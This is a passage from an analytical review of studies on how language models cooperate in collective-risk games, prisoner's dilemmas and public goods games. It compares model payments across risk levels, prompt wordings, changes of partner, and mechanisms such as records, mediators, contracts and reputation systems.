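In this game, a player who contributes x of its 40 units over the ten rounds keeps 40 − x if the group reaches the target of 120. If the group misses the target, a catastrophe destroys the player's remaining units with probability p, so the player's expected payoff is (1 − p)(40 − x).

At p = 0 these two amounts are the same, so a player loses every unit it pays, whatever the others do. The payment doesn't help the others either, because their savings are also safe.

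Contributing is also pointless once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. Six players who each contribute the maximum of 4 units add 24 in a round, so a pool below 96 before the last round cannot reach 120. Any further contribution then lowers the contributor's expected payoff, unless p = 1 and everyone will lose everything anyway.

These two situations matter because paying at a low positive risk can be reasonable. At p = 0.1, players who all pay nothing expect 36 units each, while players who split the target keep 20. A very cautious player might still prefer the 20. For example, a player who values every doubling of its savings equally regards ending with nothing as infinitely bad, so it would give up half its money to remove a 10 per cent chance of that. But neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying at zero risk.

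### The same payment at every risk

Huynh and colleagues first had six copies of each model play ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The first column below shows the average payment per player at zero risk, and the other columns cover all eleven levels.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Players paying exactly 2 every round | Groups reaching the target | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
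| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 17% | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 99.7% | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 72% | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4% | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 2% | 100% | 5.0 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | – | – | 25.5 |

Every model except Grok paid about the fair share of 20 units at every positive risk level. Their average payments below and above p = 0.5, where reaching the target starts to be worthwhile, differed by at most 0.2 units. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid at zero risk, and paid about as much as at any other level. Luna did not, but it paid about as much at a 10 per cent risk as at a 90 per cent risk. Human groups in the original experiment were more sensitive to the level of risk, as none reached the target at 10 per cent and half did at 90 per cent.

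Success rates don't measure how much players kept or how close a failed group came to the target. Gemini and Grok reached the target in every game, but Grok's players ended with a quarter as much as Gemini's because they kept paying after the pool was full. Qwen's players typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool short of the target at 108. At p = 0.9, each player in such a group expects to keep 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 units. Each would expect 4 if nobody had paid anything, and would have kept 20 if everyone had paid 2 in the tenth round as well.

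### What the prompt contributes

The models may only have been following hints at an equal split in the main prompt, or guessing at a goal that the prompt doesn't state, so Huynh and colleagues tried several other prompts.

Removing the hints didn't lower any model's payments, and Qwen's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, so the hint had been limiting how much Qwen paid. With neutral words in place of "must", "disaster" and similar ones, most models still paid at zero risk. Another version kept the neutral wording and told each player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows average payments.

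| Model | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, cash goal | 10% risk, cash goal | 90% risk, cash goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Equal payments that are best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

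When told their goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk, and Qwen contributed about a quarter as much as before. At least some of the earlier generosity therefore came from guessing at an unstated goal, not from misunderstanding the rules. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect in two-player games, where three of five models began defecting almost constantly when told to maximise their own points.

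Stating the goal did much less to make the models weigh the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini still paid the fair share when the risk was 10 per cent, which only a very cautious player would do. Only Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and didn't test a prompt that told players to maximise the group's payoff, so it isn't clear whether the goal had to be selfish or whether any explicit goal would have had the same effect.

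The researchers also asked the models, in separate calls that didn't affect the game, whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target earns more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept contributing nearly the same amount. Testing whether a model understands a game is therefore a poor way to tell whether it uses that understanding when it plays.

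### Partners who never change

In another 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues gave one model five scripted partners. Partners who always pay 4 reach the target without the model's help, and partners who always pay 0 make the target impossible to reach, so in both cases the model does best by paying nothing. It doesn't know that its partners follow a script, so it could sensibly pay for a few rounds while it learns how they play, but that reason doesn't justify paying after the outcome is certain.

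| Model | Paid before, partners pay 0 | Paid before, partners pay 4 | Paid after, partners pay 0 | Paid after, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

"Before" and "after" mean before and after the outcome becomes certain. When the partners pay nothing, this happens after six or seven rounds, and a player can pay at most 12 to 16 units in the remaining rounds. Qwen and Grok paid most of that amount even though the pool could no longer reach its target. The prompt doesn't show the running total, so some payments into a pool that has already reached its target may be due to arithmetic errors.

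The models played optimally from start to finish in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimal play was the fair share. They never found the best response when it differed from their usual payment.

The models did respond to their partners. With partners who always paid the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in payments for every model except Grok. The risk level and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would have explained half. So the strongest version of this position, that models follow a fixed script whatever happens, is wrong. Claude and Gemini stop paying when paying is clearly pointless, but they don't adjust to how much is at stake.

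### One missing payment

Self-play also doesn't show how one model's default behaviour combines with another's. Gemini's groups always met the target, but with exactly 120 units. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of six Gemini players with Qwen, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When a group entered the last round needing one fair share from each player, Qwen paid nothing 92 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for Gemini. A single missing payment can therefore leave the group at 118, which at p = 0.9 reduces each Gemini player's expected payoff from 20 units to 2.

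Qwen seems to have been responding to the round number rather than deliberately exploiting its partners, because it skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were enough. If all of its last-round zeros were changed to 2s and every other move stayed the same, 92 per cent of the 323 failed mixed games that included Qwen would have succeeded. Groups made up mostly of Claude or Grok could succeed without Qwen's last payment because they paid more than they needed to.

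The missing payment gives Qwen a small advantage. When a group with five Gemini players fails at p = 0.9, Qwen's expected payoff is 2.2 units and each Gemini player's is 2.0. If p is below 1, a player who pays less than the rest of the group always earns more than they do. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection by payoff in a population of six, which forms a single group, and Qwen became the most common model. At 90 per cent risk, that population reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, probably because many Gemini players are then in groups without Qwen and keep their 20 units. These rankings changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.

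### The same two-player game in different units

The evidence about pairs comes from changing details of a game that shouldn't affect cooperation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, testing ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Before scaling, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets a penalty of 10.

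In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is like switching from pounds to pence. Defecting still dominates, and the players know which round is last, so backward induction still leads them to defect in every round. The grim-trigger threshold for an open-ended game, (T − R) / (T − P), also stays the same. With penalties as negative payoffs, it is 2/6 before multiplying by 1,000 and 2,000/6,000 after, and both equal one third.

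Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games across five models, ten multipliers, five languages and four combinations of persona, with ten repeats of each. Both players were copies of the same model, and the prompt described each as either cooperative or selfish. The first two columns show each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers. The last two show how much higher a model's cooperation rate was, in percentage points, when it was described as cooperative than when it was described as selfish.

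| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, multipliers up to 0.1 | Persona effect, multipliers from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest rate of the five models, so it would rank last or first depending on the units. Most of the large changes occurred at the smallest multipliers, where the prompt is full of decimals, and there was no consistent trend between ordinary and very large payoffs. Studies that use small whole numbers are less exposed to this problem. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the models reacted to the size of the numbers or to how they were written.

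The persona results are stranger because, with the smallest payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok also did so with large payoffs. The game is framed as a criminal interrogation, so a model might take a "cooperative" suspect to be one who confesses, which is the defecting move in the traditional story. That wouldn't explain why the effect reverses for Claude and Gemini when the payoffs grow, and Han and colleagues leave the cause open.

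Play also changed with the language of the prompt. The prompts come from FAIRGAME, the software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues introduced in *FAIRGAME* (2025), and native speakers edited the machine translations. The Arabic and Chinese prompts still list penalties and then ask the player to maximise a reward. This makes the comparison between languages flawed, so Han and colleagues treat the five languages as five different prompts. Within each language, changing only the units still changed cooperation, and for four of the five models the change was largest in English.

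Four of these models also played the collective-risk game, so their behavior in pairs and groups can be roughly compared. Gemini's lowest cooperation rate in pairs is well above Claude's highest, yet Claude paid slightly more than Gemini in groups of six. The personas and languages in the two-player study make the levels of cooperation hard to compare, and the games differ in more than their number of players. Still, knowing which of the two cooperated more in pairs would not have helped predict which paid more in a group.

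### The same instructions in a different layout

Even the layout of a prompt can change how much a model cooperates. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

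A difference of 76 points is larger than most of the differences between models in two-player research, and few of those studies report trying a second layout. But Ye and colleagues found that changing the format of the game's history usually moved GPT-5.2's score by less than 10 points. Sensitivity to layout therefore varies with the model and the part of the prompt that changes. DeepSeek's result shows that a score can stay stable in at least one such test.

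Faulty records can add to the problem. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first release after a re-examination of the models' raw replies. It warns that errors are especially likely with reasoning models, which can use up their output limit before they give a move. Han and colleagues counted a reply as a defection if their program couldn't read it after three attempts, but they required such cases to stay at or below 2 per cent, too few to produce the changes they report.

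### Lessons from short games

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether a series of practice games, starting with a two-player game, would help models cooperate in a group. They used groups of four older models: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The groups played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player one, then a public goods game, each for three rounds. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which the program added to the players' later prompts. The final game was a ten-round public goods game in which a player could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player.

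| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three games, random order | 182.0 |
| All three games, in order | 153.6 |
| All three games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full course of lessons lowered payoffs by 27.4 per cent. The players often cited the lessons in their reasoning when they predicted that everyone would defect. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62 per cent of the reasoning they coded, compared with less than 5 per cent when the lessons were neutral remarks such as "Consider your options carefully".

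The ablation table, which compares the two kinds of lesson, lists a cooperation rate of 0.0 per cent for both. This rate can't be the share of tokens contributed. Each player receives 20 tokens a round, so players in a group that never contributes earn at most 200 tokens each over ten rounds. Each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group, a net gain of 0.6. To average 251.1 tokens, players must have contributed at least (251.1 − 200) / (10 × 0.6) ≈ 8.5 tokens a round, or 43 per cent of their tokens. The column might count something stricter, such as full contribution in every round, but it is not a useful measure of how much the two groups gave.

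Free-riding alone also cannot explain an average as low as 153.6. Contributions can only raise the group's total, so an average below 200 means that players lost tokens to punishment. Each token spent on punishing removes four from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target. The strategic lessons must therefore have led players to spend an average of at least 11.6 tokens each on punishment, regardless of how the lessons affected contributions.

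Players given the neutral lessons carried over only some bland advice from the earlier games, yet they earned 19 per cent more than players with no preparation. Part of that difference may be noise between batches, since unprepared players in the paper's communication experiments averaged only 184.4 in what appears to be the same game. If the difference is real, a few sentences with no strategic content changed the outcome considerably.

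Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that their course began with very short games, in which defecting is the rational choice, and that a course beginning with coordination games might have helped. Their design also can't isolate the effect of the two-player game, because every course that included it also included the other two games. The text of a lesson is what carried over, to a game in which cooperation would have scored higher.

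### Models that recognise the game

A model may also cooperate because its training data describes what players in a famous experiment are supposed to do. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the rules of a game and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. In the game, which is much like Flint and colleagues' word game, two players gain points by choosing the same option and lose points otherwise. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the choice. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the options is unlikely to help, because models can still recognize the game from its structure.

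Their question may prompt a model to recognize the game, so a model that can name it when asked may not be thinking about it during play. They claim only that the moves alone can't show whether a group developed a convention or reproduced one from training data.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) extends this test to 576 studies of model societies. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for studies that use models to learn about human groups.

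| Principle | Requirement | Example from the experiments above |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or outlook | Groups of identical copies fall short |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | Pal and colleagues' single-round descriptions fall short |
| Memory | Agents keep and update their own record of events | Most games put a log in the prompt instead |
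| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the result | "Must" in the climate prompt falls short |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | Textbook games usually fall short |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on people, not only with theory | Fontana and colleagues used a human baseline |

In the September 2026 version, six recent models identified the purpose of a study from its instructions in 65.2 per cent of cases, up from 50.8 per cent in a pilot with older models. The researchers conclude that recognition grows with capability, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the mix of studies may account for part of the rise. The models recognised social dilemmas and other strategic games most easily. They failed to identify the purpose in only 15.8 per cent of judgements about these games, and in only 8.8 per cent for public goods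 and common-pool games.

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six requirements. But a researcher who wants to know how models behave, rather than how people behave, doesn't need realism and may have good reason to use identical copies. Unawareness still matters, because an agent splitting a cloud-computing bill won't usually see the task described in textbook game theory terms. *The PIMMUR Principles* also reports repeating five experiments under stricter designs, which made some published effects shrink or disappear. In one, the share of cases with balanced patterns of friendship and enmity fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. None of the five was a social dilemma, so they don't show how much cooperation rates would change if models didn't recognise the game.

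### When a default is good enough

Someone who thinks cooperation carries over could accept much of this and still argue that a default which holds across settings is a kind of generalisation. Gemini's average payment stayed at 20 units at both low and high risk when Huynh and colleagues removed the hints, reworded the prompt twice, or set the sampling temperature to zero. Partners can plan around such consistent behaviour. When a catastrophe is more likely than not, the equal split is also the best the group can do, and a deployer may not care whether the model calculated that or shares equally out of habit. A model that becomes more selfish when its user asks it to is not defective either. The score then describes the model together with a prompt, and it remains useful if the deployed agent will have a similar prompt.

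The reply fails when contributing is wasteful. At a 10 per cent risk, contributing the fair share, as Gemini does, leaves each player with 20 units instead of the 36 they could expect from contributing nothing. Across all eleven risk levels, Gemini's habit lost it 21 per cent of the best possible payoff, and Grok's habit lost it 80 per cent.

A cooperative default also fails with exploitative partners. Qwen and Grok each gave away about 30 of their 40 units when grouped with five players who contributed nothing. In a group with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units, and the Grok players' owners would bear the loss. A deployer relying on a cooperative default needs to see how the model plays against partners who contribute nothing, and in games where contributing achieves nothing. A two-player test against a copy of the model or a steady cooperator covers neither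 case.

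## Whether cooperation survives a change of partners

Two-player tests usually keep the same partner throughout, whereas partners in a larger population change. Changing partners should have little effect on models with a general tendency to cooperate, but a large effect on models that cooperate because a partner can retaliate, unless those models also respond to how strangers have treated others.

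Suppose a program pairs N agents at random in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and only the victim of a defection retaliates. Defecting gains 1 point at once. In each later round, the defector meets its victim with probability 1 / (N − 1) and loses 1 point when it does. With continuation probability δ, cooperating is at least as good when

δ / ((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ (N − 1) / N.

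If only a defector's victims refuse to cooperate with it, deterring defection requires a continuation probability of at least 0.5 with two players, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. At a probability of 0.8, victims alone can deter defection in a population of at most five. If everyone can see a defector's record and refuses to cooperate with it, the threshold is 0.5 for any population size. Indirect reciprocity can therefore replace direct reciprocity, but only if strangers learn how a player has behaved and act on it.

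### Records, mediators and contracts

CoopEval, a set of tests by Tewolde and colleagues, has the same models play the same games with fixed partners and with changing partners. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described at the start. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player earns that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a player who names 4 against a 5 earns 6, and repeated undercutting leads both players down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money that the other will multiply, and the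 other decides whether to share the proceeds.

Tewolde and colleagues add a mechanism to each game, a rule change that could make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The simplest mechanism is repeating the game with the same co-players.

When partners change, each model gets new co-players at random every round, along with a record of what those players did in the last three rounds. In one version, the record covers only the co-players' own games. A fuller version also includes earlier games of the players they faced, which can show whether a past defection was a response to a defector.

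A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player who refuses to delegate then faces a defector, so delegating earns 2 points and refusing earns 1.

A contract sets payments between players for particular moves, and takes effect only if everyone signs. For example, if a defector must pay the other player 2 points, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which proposal to use. They then play the game once, so neither mechanism depends on the players meeting again.

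Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, provided the continuation probability is high enough in the repeated games. For games with changing partners, their proof uses a strategy in which each player labels every other player good or bad and cooperates only with good co-players. A good player becomes bad by defecting when all its co-players are good. Punishing a bad player does not change the punisher's own label.

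Applying those labels requires the fuller record, because in the shorter one a player who punished a defector looks just like a defector. Cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium with the shorter record, but it may depend on threats that players would rather not carry out. Three visible rounds are enough to leave a defector worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point and then loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 points in expectation while its defection stays on record.

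The proofs show only that cooperation is possible. Defection by everyone remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

### What happened when partners changed

The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. "After selection" means after simulated selection by payoff.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods (three players) | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
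|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Same co-players | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| New co-players, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| New co-players, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

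Without a mechanism, five of the six models defected almost every time in single-round games, whether or not they were reasoning models. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and contributed about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

Replacing a fixed partner with strangers lowered the score in all four games, even though the models could see the strangers' records. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total whatever the others do, so the score is also the share of moves that were cooperative, with early rounds counting for more. In pairs, cooperation fell from 77 per cent with a fixed partner to 41 per cent with new partners and a short record.

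The trust game overstates how cooperative the models were. The two players' total is 20 points whenever the first player hands over the money, even if the second keeps all of it. The 0.67 therefore measures how often the first player trusted a stranger with the money, not how often the stranger shared it.

### Pairs and trios under the same rules

CoopEval also offers one of the closest comparisons between a pair and a group. Its prisoner's dilemma and public goods game have the same grim-trigger threshold, and in both games cooperating gives the other players twice what the cooperator gives up.

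With fixed co-players, cooperation fell from 77 per cent in pairs to 33 per cent in trios. It also fell by more than half with changing partners, and from 83 to 47 per cent with a mediator. The six models played in every combination, so these figures don't depend on a model meeting copies of itself.

Much of the difference arises in the first round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often opened the repeated public goods game by free-riding. Of the 216 ways to fill three seats with six models, 189 include at least one of those three. A model that reciprocates cooperation will therefore usually be in a trio where at least one model has already defected.

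The trio's low score in the public goods game could come from the extra player, or from a game that is less familiar or harder to work out than the prisoner's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma has only two players, yet its score with a fixed partner was 0.36, about the same as the trio's 0.33, and the same three models also tended to open it by undercutting. The prisoner's dilemma prompt also leaves less to work out, since it lists all four outcomes with their points, while the public goods prompt gives a formula.

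Contracts were the only mechanism that worked as well with three players as with two. Once everyone has signed a good contract, contributing is the best move whatever the others do, so a model can contribute without relying on their cooperation or predicting their moves. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing fully at least as good for every player as any alternative.

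The total was high but unevenly split. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude would have kept 1 point if nobody had contributed. Both averages varied a lot between the three repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games.

### Why selection raised cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of selection starts with all six models equally common and runs for 1,000 steps, which is long enough for small differences in earnings to decide the outcome. If one model steadily earned 0.1 points more than another, the standard form of the update they use, with a learning rate of 0.1, would multiply its share relative to the other's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

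Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o earned less than the models that exploited it. With fixed co-players, mediators or contracts, selection raised the score to nearly 1. A defector does well among players who tolerate it, but as those players disappear, it increasingly meets players who stop cooperating with it. Models that cooperate with one another then earn the most.

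Selection also removed the gap between pairs and trios. With fixed co-players, the trio's score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Near the end, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 1.49 or 1.50 points a round, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen, which often opened by free-riding, earned between 1.24 and 1.31. The trio could sustain cooperation once it was made up of models that opened by cooperating. Selection favoured selfish strategies in the groups of 4 and 64 discussed earlier, but there the players were anonymous and the researchers had asked for selfish strategies.

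The simulation doesn't cover changing partners because it needs a payoff for each combination of models, which a game with constantly changing co-players doesn't provide. The boost from selection is therefore missing from the two settings where cooperation was weakest.

### Why records helped so little

The fuller record lowered the score in all four games, although it should have helped by showing whether a defection was justified. This may be because models handle long, nested histories badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting both versions of the record from three rounds to two raised cooperation from 41 to 49 per cent with the short version and from 36 to 54 per cent with the fuller one.

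When partners changed, models also cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. Players lack a record only at the start of a game, so this difference partly reflects a general decline in cooperation after the first round. Against a player who had defected in the previous round, models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. A population that punishes defection so reliably and rewards cooperation so little will have difficulty recovering from early defections, especially if the record doesn't show whether a player defected to punish a partner or to exploit one.

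With the short record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54 per cent at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 41 per cent at 0.8 and 32 per cent at 0.9. This seems to contradict theory, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring alone could produce the decline. The first three rounds carry about two thirds of the weight at 0.7 and just over a quarter at 0.9, so if cooperation fades over the rounds, the average will be lower at 0.9 even if the models play identically. With the fuller record, the rates were less regular, at 47, 36 and 41 per cent.

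The models can cooperate with changing partners when nobody gains by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which the best outcome is worth 5 points. With changing partners, the models averaged 4.96 points with the short record and 4.89 with the fuller one.

### A comparison with people

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) reached an apparently opposite result. Their human data came from an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. Gao and Raffo gave the same payoffs to five small open models, and most didn't cooperate less when they expected new partners.

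| Player | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Falcon 7B | above 87% | above 87% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | lower than with shuffled partners | higher than with a fixed partner |

In the shuffling condition, the prompt told the model that its opponent would change and left out any history with a particular opponent, but no actual shuffling took place. The model played against an agent that had no memory. Because the model had no record to consult and no reputation to protect, neither kind of reciprocity was possible.

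Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 points, so its opponent must have cooperated in every round too. Because the opponent had no memory and couldn't retaliate, Qwen would have earned 400 points by defecting throughout.

Phi's rise from 28 to 50 per cent may have happened because the model no longer saw earlier defections to retaliate against. With a fixed partner, the prompt contains every earlier defection, so the model can keep retaliating. But Gao and Raffo appear to have run each model only once in each condition, since they list independent repeats as future work. A single chance defection early on could therefore also explain the difference.

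Both prompts ask the model to maximise its total points, so the stated goal doesn't explain the conflict with CoopEval. Gao and Raffo also tell the model that it is a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, and they require a one-letter answer, whereas CoopEval lets most of its models reason step by step first. This difference in reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning also defected in CoopEval's single-round games.

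The choice of models probably matters more. Gao and Raffo's shuffled condition is effectively a series of single-round games, so it is fairest to compare it with CoopEval's games without a mechanism. In those games, the newer models almost always defected, and only GPT-4o, an older model, often cooperated. Gao and Raffo's small models are also mostly older. They seem to cooperate by default whoever the partner is, so changing partners doesn't reduce their cooperation. The newer models cooperate when they have something to gain from it, so they cooperate less when they can expect less in return.

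On this reading, the newer models respond more like people. Their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by about half when partners changed, as people's did. This comparison is limited because the models could see records of their new partners. Tewolde and colleagues also cite an older trust-game experiment in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

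### A society of anonymous partners

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small models in a society of five agents. In each episode, every agent plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four, and the prompt states the number of rounds. An agent sees the moves of the current match and the moves from earlier episodes, but without names. It can therefore reciprocate within a match, but it can't recognise agents it has met before, so reputations can't form.

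All five agents run on the same model. In some societies, two of them are prompted to be "resilient cooperators", who forgive quickly and don't defect near the end. The last column of the table shows how this changed the cooperation rate of the other three. The middle column shows how much more a model cooperated with generous scripted partners than with extortionate ones in a separate test. Both columns are in percentage points.

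| Model | Generous minus extortionate partner | Effect of two resilient cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | +53 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (reasoning) | +33 | +11.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B (reasoning) | +2 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −11.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7 | −8.9 |

The positive effects that Jung and colleagues describe as a spillover from the cooperators to the rest of the society may be limited to matches against the cooperators themselves. An agent without the instruction plays two of its four matches against resilient cooperators, so Qwen's rise of 14 points could come entirely from a rise of 28 points in those two matches, which would be ordinary direct reciprocity within a pair. Llama and Gemma became less cooperative alongside cooperators, which is a poor sign for groups that rely on a few generous members. With all five models, the resilient cooperators also cooperated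 less in the mixed society than in one where every agent had the same instruction, by 3.5 points for Qwen and 23.5 for Gemma.

The test with scripted partners is hard to interpret. An extortionate partner defects in the first round, never cooperates after the model has defected, and cooperates only some of the time after the model has cooperated. If the model always cooperates, the harsher of the two versions cooperates in about 64 per cent of rounds, so the model scores 3 × 0.64 ≈ 1.9 points a round. A model that always defects scores 1. Jung and colleagues treat continued cooperation here as passive compliance. It does reward the extortioner, who scores about 3.7, but it also gives the model its highest score.

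Some of the models' difficulty came from how they framed the problem. In its written reasoning, Qwen sometimes assumed that the partner would cooperate with a fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, so defecting always looks better. This assumption leaves out how Qwen's move affects the partner's next one. When a sentence reminded Qwen that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, its gap between generous and extortionate partners widened from 53 to 80 points. In the mixed society, the same reminder raised cooperation and delayed the first defection. The reminder had little effect on Llama.

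Jung and colleagues also gave models a single-round game with a stranger whose reputation was a number from −5 to +5, which rose by one for each recent cooperation and fell by one for each defection. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high scorers than with low scorers, and the other two models 37 points more. Telling a model that its own move would be public raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the other two. Models can therefore use a reputation given as a single number, which may be easier than reading CoopEval's nested records. However, the strangers were invented, and the test did not examine whether reputations would last in a population.

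### Reputations that agents build themselves

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the agents produce the reputations. After each meeting, an agent writes short descriptions of its partner and itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. If it is pleased or displeased with the meeting, it can share its opinion with other agents, who update their own descriptions. Each agent then decides whether it is willing to meet its partner again.

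Ren and colleagues ran this system, called RepuNet, in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game. Cooperation held up in all three only with RepuNet. Cooperative agents formed tightly connected clusters and cut off those who exploited others. Unlike people, the agents preferred sharing praise to sharing complaints.

Agents in RepuNet can refuse a partner, which CoopEval doesn't allow. In CoopEval, an agent can punish a stranger with a bad record only by defecting, and that defection goes on the punisher's own record. Removing any one part of RepuNet lowered cooperation, so neither the reputations nor the choice of partners seems to be enough alone.

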